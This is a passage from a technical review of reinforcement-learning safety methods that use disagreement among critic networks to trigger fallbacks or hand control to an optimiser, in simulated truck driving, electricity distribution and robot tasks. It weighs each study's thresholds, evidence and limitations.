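| EQN | 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN | 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| EQN | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Most of the reduction in the collision rate from 0.9% came from limiting randomness. Adding the limit on spread removed the last 0.3% and lengthened the average crossing by only 1.7 seconds. A tighter limit on randomness achieved the same result but added 24 seconds. The networks' disagreement therefore seems to have identified some dangerous cases that the estimate of randomness missed. But 0.3% is only about three collisions per 1,000 episodes, and the table has no run with a limit on spread alone.

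Randomness matters more when traffic is sparse. An agent that maximized its average return there drove past the obstacles at full speed and collided in 10.8% of episodes, even though its predicted distribution included a small chance of a crash. An agent trained to maximize the average of the worst half of outcomes slowed down and collided in only 0.1% of episodes, but it took 24.0 seconds to cross, compared with 15.8 seconds for the first agent. The danger from hidden cars was part of normal training, so a limit on the critics' spread could miss it, as with the windy cliff ledge.

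Hoel and colleagues tested the truck in unfamiliar traffic by raising the top speed of the other cars from 15 m/s in training to as much as 25 m/s. The truck started close to the crossing with a clear view, so that hidden cars would not affect the result. Without a limit on spread, collisions increased with speed. With a strict limit, collisions stayed near zero but timeouts rose, because the truck stopped and often did not get across within 100 seconds. Caution may be the right response to unfamiliar traffic, but the fallback had no way to get the truck across.

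The alarm also depended on the strength of the random priors and the number of networks, which had much less effect on ordinary driving. With ten critics and no random priors, the agent collided in 3.0% of normal episodes, compared with 1.5% at the preferred prior strength. Using three networks instead of ten also gave a collision rate of 3.0%. These agents still drove reasonably well in normal traffic, but with weak priors or few networks the spread was a poor indicator of unfamiliar traffic. Good performance in familiar conditions is therefore weak evidence that the alarm works.

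EQN also needs more computation. Training took 96 hours, compared with 72 for ten ordinary critics and 12 for a DQN. Hoel notes in his doctoral thesis, *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning* (2021), that each decision requires a pass through the network for every combination of quantile and ensemble member. With 32 quantiles and ten networks, that is 320 passes, though they can run in parallel.

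### What dividing by the mean does

One advantage of the coefficient of variation over the plain spread is that it does not depend on the units of reward, because the mean and the spread scale together. Hoel and colleagues point out that EQN's limits do depend on these units.

In return, the ratio depends on where zero lies. Suppose the critics have the same spread, 0.05, for five actions at the intersection, where the threshold is 0.2:

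| Mean value | Coefficient of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.06 | Allowed |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | Allowed |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | Refused |
| −0.1 | −0.50 | Allowed |
| −0.9 | −0.06 | Allowed |

The ratio is undefined when the mean is zero. When the mean is negative, the ratio is negative too, so the rule as both papers define it allows the action no matter how much the critics disagree. If the only choices were the actions worth 0.1 and −0.1, the rule would refuse the better one and take the worse one, without ever using the fallback.

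Using the absolute value of the mean would fix the sign, but an action worth −0.9, which is almost certain to end in a crash, would still pass because its ratio is small. If the rule refused every other action, the agent would take that one instead of braking. A separate minimum on the mean value would prevent this. The rule eliminated all collisions in the ordinary intersection tests, so the flaw evidently caused none there.

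Dividing by the mean can also help, because the ratio rises when all the critics' estimates fall from a positive value towards zero, even if their spread stays the same. With a spread of 0.04, the ratio is 0.05 at a mean of 0.8 and 0.4 at a mean of 0.1. The alarm therefore responds to low expected reward as well as to disagreement, much like the CoinRun score that combined the two. The graph shows only the ratio, so the rise before the intersection crash could have come from a growing spread, a falling mean or both.

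Adding a constant to every reward also changes the ratio. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 to each reward adds 100 to every value. The best policy stays the same, and so does the spread if the critics learn the constant correctly.

| Change to every reward | Mean | Spread | Coefficient of variation | Result at a threshold of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1.5 | 0.03 | Refused |
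| Add 1 | 150 | 1.5 | 0.01 | Allowed |
| Subtract 0.45 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.30 | Refused |

On the highway, a crash ends the episode, so adding a constant to every reward would also change how bad a crash is compared with driving on. But the example still shows why thresholds from different tasks are not comparable. The intersection threshold is ten times the highway threshold, but the intersection agent did not necessarily tolerate ten times as much uncertainty. The highway agent collects points every second, which raises its mean values and lowers its ratios.

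### The fallback has to be safe

On the highway, hard braking is both one of the ten actions that the critics score and the fallback when no action passes the threshold. In that case, the critics also disagree too much about hard braking, but the truck brakes hard anyway because the designer judged it safe.

That judgment was right for the stopped vehicle, but it would be less clearly right if the car doing 55 m/s were directly behind the truck. The car would already be closing at 30 m/s, and each second of hard braking would add another 4 m/s. The reward function penalizes the truck for making others brake sharply, but the fallback does not account for this danger.

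In the EQN study, always stopping would sometimes have left the truck standing in the intersection, where it could cause more collisions. The backup policy therefore stops the truck only if it can stop before the crossing. Otherwise it follows the agent's original recommendation, even though the uncertainty check has just rejected it. At 15 m/s and the maximum braking of 3 m/s², the truck needs 37.5 metres to stop, so rejecting an action any closer to the crossing has no effect.

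Both doctoral theses therefore treat disagreement as one safeguard among several. Hoel assumes that a separate safety layer checks every decision. Uncertainty estimates, he says, could reduce how often that layer has to step in, but could not guarantee safety alone. Tram places the learned agent between a module that limits the allowed actions in advance and one that can brake in an emergency. He also suggests high uncertainty could trigger a switch to a model trained for other conditions, so the car would not have to rely on one default action.

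### What the tests leave open

The researchers tested the rule on highway driving in a few hand-built scenes that they knew would be new to the trained agent. These tests show that the rule can work, but not how often it misses dangers or raises false alarms. Estimating those rates would require a random sample of unfamiliar scenes, including harmless ones.

Checking the speeds and directions of nearby vehicles against the training range would have been much simpler and might also have worked. The agent receives the positions and speeds of these vehicles as input. In training, cars on the highway aimed for 15 to 35 m/s. The stopped vehicle was at 0 m/s, the speeding one was at 55 m/s, and oncoming vehicles were moving in the wrong direction, so the check could have flagged all three. It would also have caught most of the fast traffic in the intersection studies. None of the three papers compares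 its rule with such a check.

Still, in the speeding-car scene the critics disagreed more about changing lane than about gentle braking, so the rule could refuse the first and allow the second, which a range check alone could not do. How reliably the rule makes this distinction is unknown, because the studies do not compare the critics' disagreement about individual actions with the harm that follows from them. The studies set the limits mainly from normal driving or by trying several values, but the next section describes a threshold based on harmful states.

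### Later driving systems

Later work still measures disagreement but often uses it differently. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports the variance of an ensemble's Q-values in three example cases after about 30,000 training episodes. The variance was 0.005 in a case that had come up 431 times in training and 0.017 in the most uncertain case. The order is as expected, but three chosen examples cannot show how often the measure would be wrong.

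*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) also trains an ensemble with bootstrapping and random priors, but uses a safety filter to correct the agent's proposed action rather than refuse it outright. The filter is based on control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions for staying within a safe set of states. The combined estimate of randomness and disagreement adjusts how much slack the filter allows. This avoids an abrupt switch to hard braking, but it requires a usable mathematical description of which states are safe.

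The most detailed recent results come from *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent gets help from an expert while learning to cross intersections without traffic lights in CARLA, a driving simulator. The expert, a rule-based driver with full knowledge of the surrounding traffic, takes over when either disagreement or estimated randomness exceeds a chosen percentile of its recent values. The threshold therefore adapts as the agent learns and does not depend on the units of reward.

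The table shows the share of successful crossings at intersections not in the training set. Traffic density is the number of vehicles as a share of the maximum.

| Training method | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 0.670 | 0.553 |
| Expert takes over for one step at a time | 0.673 | 0.527 |
| Expert takes over for five steps, then five steps without help | 0.735 | 0.607 |
| Same five-step pattern, with help available for 75% of training | 0.642 | 0.471 |

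In the two middle rows, the agent could receive help during 50% of training. One-step advice brought no clear gain, while longer advice triggered by the same kind of uncertainty helped, probably because a single corrected action does not show the agent a complete manoeuvre. Too much help made the agent perform worse than no help. The timing and length of a handoff can therefore matter as much as the signal that starts it, at least when the purpose is to teach.

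After training, the agent no longer has access to the expert. Abouelazm and colleagues tested an alarm that stops the trained agent's car when the estimated randomness of the chosen action's return exceeds the 90th percentile of values from a validation set. The alarm does not use disagreement among the critics. It raised the success rate to 76.1% of crossings at the lower traffic density and 67.2% at the higher one, but the gain at the lower density was smaller than the variation between runs.

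## An electricity network: handing control to an optimiser when critics disagree

A 2026 simulation study of electricity distribution measured how closely the critics' disagreement followed the resulting harm, which none of the driving studies did. It tested whether one disagreement score could detect unfamiliar days, predict how badly those days would go, and trigger a handover of control to a conventional optimiser. The score did well at all three, but it outperformed simple novelty detectors mainly at predicting harm.

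### The network and its controller

A distribution network carries electricity from substations to homes and businesses. The agent sets the network's adjustable equipment, such as transformers, batteries and local generators, once an hour for a simulated day. It earns more reward when the network is cheaper to operate, and incurs a constraint cost when voltages stray too far from their normal level or lines carry too much power. A failure by the simulator to find any consistent flow of power is weighted 1,000 times as heavily as the other violations.

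Training maximizes the reward minus λ times the constraint cost, where the multiplier λ adjusts as the agent learns. The critics estimate the future total of this combined quantity, so their estimates can differ over constraint violations as well as money.

The study uses a medium-voltage network mainly for illustration. Its main figures come from a low-voltage network with 907 connection points, 51 solar units, 102 controllable generators and 13 batteries. Each action is a set of 286 numbers that an actor proposes and the critics evaluate.

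### Critics that predict whole distributions

Each critic predicts the quantiles of the return rather than only its mean. Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta (2022), in *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control*, had already proposed an ensemble of this kind, partly to help check an agent's quality after deployment. The electricity system adds dropout and runs each critic several times on the same action. On the medium-voltage network, five critics with four runs each give 20 predicted distributions for one action.

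Each critic trains towards a target computed by a slowly updated copy of itself, so uncertainty about later hours can propagate back to the current hour, as in MSG.

A diversity term keeps the critics from becoming too similar. If μᵢ is critic i's mean estimate, the training loss is

average loss of the critics − β · average of (μᵢ − μⱼ)² over all pairs

where β sets the strength of the term. Unlike EDAC's term, which acts on the critics' gradients, this one pushes apart the values themselves, at the very states and actions the agent has experienced. It resembles the variance reward that An and colleagues tried, which left too little contrast between recorded and random actions.

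The electricity critics' disagreement still differed strongly between ordinary and unfamiliar days, so the diversity term evidently did not ruin the score. But the size of the disagreement depends on β as well as on missing data. The ordinary loss grows in proportion to a large error, while the diversity term grows with the square of the gap between critics, so critics that are far enough apart could in principle keep lowering the total loss by moving further apart. The study varies the number of critics and the dropout rate but not β, so it does not show how much the diversity term contributed to the disagreement.

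During training, the agent uses the disagreement score as an exploration bonus, much as SUNRISE does, to choose among several variations on the actor's proposed action. On the low-voltage network, the agent reached a wider range of operating conditions this way than with fixed random noise added to its actions, and a larger share of those conditions stayed within the network's limits. In deployment, high disagreement is treated as a reason not to trust the agent.

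### Separating disagreement from randomness

The system uses the definitions of uncertainty from *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Bengs and colleagues, 2023), which treats a set of predictions as a belief about which probability distribution is correct and measures each kind of uncertainty as a distance. Epistemic uncertainty is the distance from that belief to the nearest one that puts all its weight on a single distribution, however wide. Aleatoric uncertainty is the distance to the nearest belief that puts weight only on distributions that each predict one outcome with certainty.

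Sale and colleagues set out criteria for measures of uncertainty. For example, epistemic uncertainty should not fall when beliefs become more dispersed around the same average, and it should not change when beliefs shift without becoming more dispersed. The usual measures, which come from information theory, can violate both of these criteria. Sale and colleagues proved that their distance-based measures satisfy all the criteria, but only for classification, where the possible outcomes are a fixed list of labels.

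The electricity study extends the definitions to returns. It measures the squared distance between two distributions as the average squared gap between their matching quantiles, which leads to two simple formulas:

- epistemic score = average squared distance of the predicted distributions from their average
- aleatoric score = average variance of the predicted distributions

Averaging the critics' quantiles gives the average distribution, so its 10th percentile is the mean of the critics' 10th percentiles. In the following example, two critics each predict two equally likely returns.

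| First critic | Second critic | Epistemic score | Aleatoric score | Variance of the two means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 20 | 0 or 20 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 or 6 | 14 or 16 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 8 or 12 | 2 or 18 | 9 | 34 | 0 |

In the top row, the critics all predict the same uncertain outcome. In the middle row, each critic predicts a narrow range of returns, but they disagree about where that range lies. In the bottom row, the critics' means are all 10, but they disagree about how far the return could fall. Their average distribution has returns of 5 or 15. Each critic's returns are 3 away from those values, so the squared distance is 9.

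The electricity study uses the same epistemic formula as Clements and colleagues but a different aleatoric one. Clements and colleagues average the distributions first and then take the variance, which gives 25 in the bottom row, where the electricity study's formula gives 34. Their two parts add up to the total variance, which is also 34, as the law of total variance would suggest. The electricity study's parts add up to 43, because disagreement about the width of the distribution enters both.

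The study tests the aleatoric score by adding noise to the environment, and the score rises as it should. The score also fluctuates less between runs than the variance predicted by a single critic, as expected, because it averages the variances predicted by individual critics.

Only the epistemic score can trigger a handoff, so the agent keeps control even when the critics agree that an action has a real chance of overloading a line. In the truck study by Hoel and colleagues, the limit on randomness prevented most of the collisions, so leaving it out could matter on a network where routine operation carries some risk.

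### Setting the threshold on bad outcomes

Most alarms in earlier sections set their threshold from normal operation, which fixes the rate of false alarms. The electricity system instead fixes the rate of missed failures, because it sets its threshold from states in which the agent did badly.

1. The developer runs the trained agent on days set aside for this purpose, with artificial disturbances such as surges in demand, losses of solar power and price spikes.
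2. For each state, the developer compares the agent's future constraint cost and reward with those of a reference policy, which stands for the best possible control.
3. The states where the agent falls too far short become the calibration set. In the tests, the shortfall had to be three times the acceptable level.
4. The threshold is the score below which a chosen share of these bad states falls.
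5. In operation, the optimiser takes over whenever the score for the agent's proposed action reaches the threshold.

Suppose ten bad states have scores of 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14, 20 and 30, and five harmless ones have scores of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 7. A developer who accepts missing 10% of the bad states sets the threshold at 3, and the system hands over nine bad states and two harmless ones. Accepting 20% raises the threshold to 5, and the system then hands over eight bad states and one harmless one.

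This choice suits a setting where a missed failure costs much more than an unnecessary handoff. It does not guarantee the same miss rate in operation. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, worked out when such a guarantee is possible. With n dangerous calibration cases, their warning system misses a new dangerous case with probability at most

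ε + 1/(n + 1)

where ε is the chosen share. With 30 cases, the second term adds about 3 percentage points. A guarantee of 5% needs at least 20 dangerous cases, since with fewer the system has to warn every time.

The proof assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the combined list is equally likely. This assumption fails if an electricity network's next emergency does not resemble the artificial disturbances, which may happen. The electricity study also uses the percentile without correcting for sample size. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers each case separately. Luo and colleagues point out that misses can be correlated, which matters more to the operator of a large fleet than to one driver. A network operator is in a similar position to the fleet operator, because one unusual heatwave could produce many bad hours that the score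 misses.

Luo and colleagues also note that a system that always warns meets any such guarantee. A poor score therefore need not raise the miss rate on the calibration cases, but it causes more unnecessary handoffs. Using harmless cases as well as harmful ones can reduce these handoffs. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a quadcopter warning system that used both safe flights and 25 unsafe ones gave fewer false alarms than a system that used only the unsafe flights, with the same guaranteed miss rate.

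### Spotting unfamiliar days

The study tests the score on several kinds of unfamiliar day. Some have noisy or falsified sensor readings, while the network behaves normally. Others have disturbed patterns of demand, sunshine or prices. Some use real data the agent has not seen, including smart-meter readings from London households. Another set comes from a generative model trained on ordinary days, so its days are only slightly unusual.

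On the medium-voltage network, the disagreement score rose for every kind of unusual data, mildly for slightly unusual days and changes in the rhythm of demand and solar power, and much more for heavy sensor noise and real data from elsewhere. It generally rose under falsified readings too, especially when the simulated attacker knew the agent's internals. However, that attacker was trying only to distort the critics' estimates of return or cost. An attacker who knew about the alarm could also try to keep the critics' disagreement low.

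On the low-voltage network, the study compares the score with four standard novelty detectors. Each measures how unusual the actor's internal features are relative to those on ordinary days, for instance by their distance to the five nearest examples.

| Method | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, 11 critics | 0.986 | 5.8% |
| Disagreement, 9 critics | 0.981 | 5.9% |
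| Disagreement, 7 critics | 0.971 | 6.1% |
| Disagreement, 5 critics | 0.979 | 7.8% |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.977 | 5.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.976 | 6.0% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.973 | 6.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 8.4% |

The differences are small. Seven critics had a lower AUROC than five, and their results varied by about 0.016 between models, more than the gap between most of the methods. Five critics were nearly as good as eleven, apart from a somewhat higher false-positive rate. A designer who only wanted to recognise unfamiliar days could use the nearest-neighbour detector instead of training an ensemble.

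These figures use one score for each whole day. A live system has to decide in the first hour, before it has data for the rest of the day, so its hourly decisions may be less accurate than the table suggests.

### Ranking days by harm

The study then tests whether higher scores go with worse outcomes among the unfamiliar days. It measures harm as the agent's lost reward and extra constraint cost, both relative to the reference policy. The table gives the rank correlations and how much they vary between trained models.

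| Score | Lost reward | Extra constraint cost |
|---|---|---|
| Critic disagreement | 0.61 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.12 |
| Gaussian mixture | −0.22 ± 0.19 | 0.04 ± 0.36 |
| Kernel density estimate | −0.17 ± 0.21 | 0.11 ± 0.30 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.16 ± 0.21 | 0.08 ± 0.35 |
| Nearest neighbours | −0.17 ± 0.21 | 0.09 ± 0.34 |

The novelty detectors recognised unfamiliar days almost as well as disagreement did, but they were little or no help in predicting which of those days would go badly. The days they ranked as more novel tended to lose slightly less reward. This is the clearest evidence so far that value disagreement can carry information about harm that novelty alone does not.

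With a correlation of 0.61, the day with the higher score would have the larger loss in only about 72% of pairs, if scores and losses followed a joint normal distribution. For constraint cost, the figure would be about 66%. By comparison, the score ranked an unfamiliar day above an ordinary one in about 98% of pairs. A correlation across all the days also doesn't show how well the score identifies the few worst, which would matter most to an operator who could hand over control only occasionally.

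One plausible reason for the advantage is that the critics learn from returns. Where the agent might break the electricity network's limits, the possible returns cover a wider range, so the same relative error produces a larger disagreement. The novelty detectors give similar scores to an unusually quiet day and an unusually stressful one if both are equally far from the training data. In the theory behind MSG, rewards don't affect the disagreement, but that result applies to infinitely wide neural networks, and real critics can learn features that reflect what matters for the return.

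The correlation may also come partly from differences between kinds of disturbance. If heavy sensor noise produces large disagreement and large losses, while slightly unusual days produce little of either, the overall correlation will be high even if the score cannot rank two noisy days correctly. Calculating the correlation separately for each kind of disturbance would settle this. The comparison also leaves out an obvious alternative score, the critics' mean estimate, which should fall when they predict poor outcomes.

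The study converts each model's scores to percentiles before combining results from different models, because separately trained ensembles produce raw scores on different scales. A score of 5 might be unusually high for one ensemble and ordinary for another with the same design and task. A threshold therefore applies only to the trained model it was set for, and an operator who retrains the agent has to run it through bad states again to find a new threshold.

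### What the handoffs achieved

With the threshold set to miss 10% of the bad calibration states, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of the held-out episodes. This removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost in the states where the agent did badly, and 90.7% of the lost reward. Raising the miss rate to 20% reduced handoffs to 61.5% of episodes, which still removed 88.0% of the excess constraint cost.

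Part of this benefit comes from using the optimiser so often. If the optimiser removed all the excess cost wherever it took over, handing over 75.8% of episodes at random would remove about 75.8% of the excess on average. Compared with random handover, the score therefore added about 18 percentage points at the stricter setting and at least 26 at the looser one. The looser setting left the agent in charge of 38.5% of episodes with only 12% of the excess cost remaining, so the score found a sizeable group of days that the agent could handle. Moving from the looser setting to the stricter one would hand over another 14.3% of episodes to remove a further 6% of the excess.

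With a handoff rate above 60%, the agent seldom works alone in these tests. That may be reasonable on days chosen to be difficult, but the study reports no handoff rate for ordinary days. The false-positive rates in the detection test don't show how often the rule would interrupt the agent on those days, because they come from a different threshold.

In another test, the study ranks the unfamiliar days by score and gives the highest-scoring ones to the optimiser, without fixing a threshold in advance. As the optimiser handles more days, fewer days exceed a constraint cost of 1,887, the median for the agent alone, and the 95th percentile of the cost also falls. But both figures would fall if the days were chosen at random, so this test also needs a comparison with random handoffs.

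### A fallback that is always available

The optimiser uses a simplified version of the power-flow equations to find the cheapest settings for the current hour that keep the network within its limits. In the simulation, it is available every hour and can take over immediately. The handoffs' success depends on this availability at least as much as on the score.

It is also unclear why the agent should be in charge at all. A learned policy can save battery power for an evening peak, which the optimiser cannot do deliberately because it considers one hour at a time. But a conventional planner that looks further ahead did better than the agent on the low-voltage network. Run offline as a reference, the planner kept within every limit and earned an average reward of −16.53. In one of the tested configurations, the agent earned −17.58 with a small number of violations. The agent would need some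 other advantage, such as faster decisions, to justify the added complexity.

Falsified sensor readings are a harder case for this fallback. An optimiser that relied on the same false readings as the agent would solve the wrong problem, possibly with no sign of trouble. Unless the optimiser had an independent source of data, the handoff could fail even if the score correctly flagged the risk.

The results come from one developer's system in simulation, and the calibration needs a reference policy to show how well the agent could have done from each state. On a real network, an operator would have to estimate this from a model and would have few emergencies to check the estimate against.

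Handing control to a person is more demanding still. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which agents ran a simulated power grid and could warn a human operator. Each warning used one unit of the operator's attention. The agent regained 1.5 units a day and could hold at most three. A warning counted only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before a failure, so that the operator had time to study the problem. For an agent that decides once an hour, this budget would allow about one warning in every 16 decisions. The electricity system's rule also gives no advance notice, because it hands over the same decision that triggers it.

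The winning agent gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of eight. Both relied largely on rules about overloaded lines rather than on disagreement between critics. Marot and colleagues then tested a simple rule that sends a warning when one line is out of service and another is overloaded. It gave successful warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios when the agent did nothing to control the grid, but in only 10 when a capable agent was in charge. The capable agent often fixed the overload itself, so the warning used up attention needlessly, and its failures had more complicated causes. Adding simulated line failures to the rule raised successes to 21 for the passive agent but only 13 for the capable one.

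## Cost critics and falling value estimates as signals of harm

The electricity critics estimated money and constraint violations as one number, so their disagreement could come from either. A more direct approach is to train critics on harm alone. Another is to estimate how likely an agent is to finish its task and intervene when that estimate falls or stops rising. Researchers have tried both, mainly on simulated robots and robot arms.

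### Critics that estimate harm

A cost critic is a Q-function that estimates future cost instead of future reward. The designer chooses what counts as a cost, such as a collision or excessive force. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, use a version that works like a probability. With c = 1 for a safety violation and 0 otherwise, the target is

y = c + (1 − c) · γ · Q_risk(s′, a′)

The target excludes everything after a violation, so it stays between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an action that is certain to cause a violation five steps later has a risk of 0.59.

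A cost critic can therefore signal harm early and distinguish harmful actions from unfamiliar ones. But its training data must include examples of harm. If the data contain no violations, every member of an ensemble may learn to predict zero cost everywhere, and neither the mean nor the spread of their predictions would indicate danger. Osband and colleagues warned of the same problem for rewards.

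### BCPPO: a penalty for disagreement about cost

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, train five cost critics and discourage the policy from actions on which they disagree. The critics have different starting weights, and random masks drop a fifth of the data for each one, but they all share one target. The penalty is

penalty = β · h · spread(s, a)

The constant h comes from a formula that Louis Bachelier published in 1900 for pricing options. It gives the expected amount by which a normally distributed quantity exceeds a chosen level. BCPPO sets that level at the critics' mean plus about 1.8 times their spread, so the mean cancels and only the spread remains. With the default settings, h is about 0.014 and β is 0.15, so the penalty is about 0.2% of the spread. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the formula offers a way to interpret the penalty but adds no information about uncertainty.

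BCPPO extends PPO with a limit on average cost, enforced by a multiplier λ that rises when the average exceeds the limit. The same λ scales the disagreement penalty, so disagreement has no effect while λ is zero. λ was positive in 14.2% of logged updates across the main runs, but in only 0.1% on the simulated ant. BCPPO discards the critics after training, so they can't warn of harm during deployment.

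Hou and colleagues compared BCPPO with six other methods on five simulated tasks, running each method five times on each task (175 runs in all). The cost was a small penalty for large actions plus a large penalty whenever the magnitude of the observation vector exceeded 15. They measured the average return and the cost in the worst of 20 test episodes.

On Push1, a navigation task, BCPPO had the highest return (0.72) and the lowest worst-episode cost (0.198, against 0.282 for the next best). On Hopper, its worst-episode cost was 0.013 and its return was 773, compared with 0.099 and 3,498 for a method that limits only average cost. No other method had both a higher return and a lower worst-episode cost than BCPPO on any task.

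The penalty itself may explain little of this. In shorter runs, removing the penalty lowered the worst-episode cost from 0.414 to 0.356 on Button1 but raised it from 0.515 to 0.550 on Push1. Results varied so much between runs that neither change is reliable.

### Whether disagreement about cost tracks harm

Hou and colleagues also tested the spread directly, using 223,607 steps from 15 trained policies.

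| What the spread had to identify | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Steps that incurred the large charge | 0.868 |
| Actions altered by random noise | 0.568 |
| The 10% of steps with the largest errors in estimated cost | 0.520 |

The first result, though it looks strong, comes from only seven policies, because the other eight never incurred the charge. The designers also defined harm as an unusually large observation, so harm and unfamiliarity largely coincide in this test. The spread was measured on the step that incurred the charge, so the figure does not show that the spread would have given a warning beforehand. The test includes no AUROC for the critics' mean cost, which might have performed as well as the spread.

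The last row shows that the spread was almost no help in finding the critics' worst errors. Its rank correlation with error size was −0.03.

In a further experiment, the critics were retrained without a fifth of the possible situations. The AUROC for recognising the missing fifth was 0.753, compared with 0.585 for critics that had lost the same amount of data at random. The spread therefore responds to gaps in the data, but its correlation with error hardly improved when the critics shared a target. The correlation rose by 0.128 when they learned from complete recorded costs instead, although a second way of choosing the missing data did not show this benefit. Hou and colleagues suggest that bias in a shared target can make disagreement diverge from error, which fits the argument behind MSG.

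They caution that disagreement can come from limited data or unstable training, and that neither proves an action unsafe.

### The Uncertain Safety Critic

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) keeps an exploring agent safer by deliberately overestimating its chance of failure. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that this can make all actions look similarly dangerous, which leaves the policy with little guidance. Their Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) is most cautious where it is uncertain and expects high costs.

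USC is a single critic, so it cannot measure disagreement. For each recorded step it computes

u(s, a) = gᵀ (Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + δI)⁻¹ g

where g is the gradient of the cost estimate with respect to the critic's weights, the sum covers the steps in the current batch, and δ keeps the calculation stable. The score is large when g points in a direction that few other steps share, so the rest of the batch barely constrains the estimate.

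The weight on caution is log(1 + u), doubled if the estimated cost is above the batch average. A step with u = 0.5 and a low cost gets a weight of 0.41, while one with u = 10 and a high cost gets 4.8.

After each update, USC selects the most uncertain steps and trains the critic towards costs interpolated from similar steps where the critic's predictions are confident. Interpolation adds no new evidence, and if a harmful action has mostly safe neighbours, its interpolated cost will be too low.

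Bethell and colleagues tested USC on six simulated tasks. The table gives average reward and average cost for five of them. On the sixth, all the methods performed similarly.

| Task | No safety critic | Ordinary safety critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
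| CarButton2 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The paper's headline figure is a reduction in violations of about 40%, close to USC's improvement on CarButton1 over no safety critic. Compared with the conservative critic, USC cut costs by 3% to 18% on four tasks and by 93% on HalfCheetah, but raised them by 8% on CarButton1. USC's clearest advantage is that it usually gave up less reward.

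On CarGoal2, Bethell and colleagues also compared each critic's map of estimated costs with the true one. USC's error in the slope of the map was 0.10, against 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative one. But the conservative critic had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe areas, 0.04 against USC's 0.08, although the ranges overlap. The best critic for training may therefore not be the best one for refusing actions, because training uses the slope to adjust the policy and an alarm uses the contrast. The study does not test whether u is higher for harmful actions.

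### Handing over on risk or uncertainty

SEVI uses a safety critic to switch control from a robot's main policy to a recovery policy while the robot is learning. A single network estimates both the risk of an action and the uncertainty of that estimate. If either exceeds its threshold, the recovery policy takes over until the main policy's proposed actions pass both checks. The recovery policy learned from people steering the robot away from near-failures.

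Shithil and Liu tested the method on two simulated tasks and on a real robot arm inserting a USB plug. It had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than recovery-based methods, which typically rely on predicted risk alone. They also report that its uncertainty estimates, which take one pass through one network, are better calibrated than those from ensembles or dropout.

Handing over control when uncertainty is high can also cause needless interventions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a case in which a safety critic overestimated the danger after conditions changed. Its uncertainty rose sharply at the same time, and the safety layer changed actions that needed no correction.

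### Human data when Q-networks disagree

Critic disagreement can also indicate when a learning robot would benefit most from human examples. *Offline Robot Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Human Expert Sampling* (Kumar and Kuzovkin, 2022) uses many recordings of a mediocre agent and a smaller set from an expert, which makes up about a fifth of the total. Before each update, the method computes the variance of the estimates from ten Q-networks. If the variance is above 16, the next batch comes from the expert data, and otherwise from the mediocre agent's.

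The method was tested on two simulated walking robots and on a simulated mobile robot that uses a camera to find a monolith. On the cheetah, one of the walking robots, it learned more than twice as fast as training on a random mixture. On the monolith task, random mixing needed about five times as many human demonstrations to match it.

Q-networks disagree most early in training, so the gain may come from using expert data more often than the random mixture did, rather than from using it at better moments. A comparison that drew the same share of expert data at random moments would settle this. The threshold is the same in all three tasks, although their rewards are on different scales. The expert data existed in advance, so nobody took control of a robot.

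### ACRO: predicting failure from recent values

*ACRO* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) intervenes while a robot arm is working. The arm runs a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. ACRO leaves that model unchanged and adds a critic that estimates the probability of finishing the task in time if the arm carries out its proposed action. The critic learns from recorded successful and failed attempts.

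A simple classifier uses the last eight estimates to predict whether the attempt will fail. Lee, Kim and colleagues set its threshold so that it raises a false alarm on about one in five successful attempts. It then detected 76% of failures in SimplerEnv, a simulator of tabletop tasks, and 85% in RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks. They measured these rates on the same attempts they used to set the threshold, so the rates may be somewhat optimistic.

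A false-alarm rate of one in five is tolerable here because failures are common. The unaided model failed 236 of the 600 main RoboCasa trials. At the rates above, there would be about 201 correct alarms and 73 false ones, so 73% of alarms would be correct.

After an alarm, the arm moves back along its path to the position with the best estimated prospects and tries again. The time spent moving back counts towards the limit.

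| Setting | Success without ACRO | Success with ACRO |
|---|---|---|
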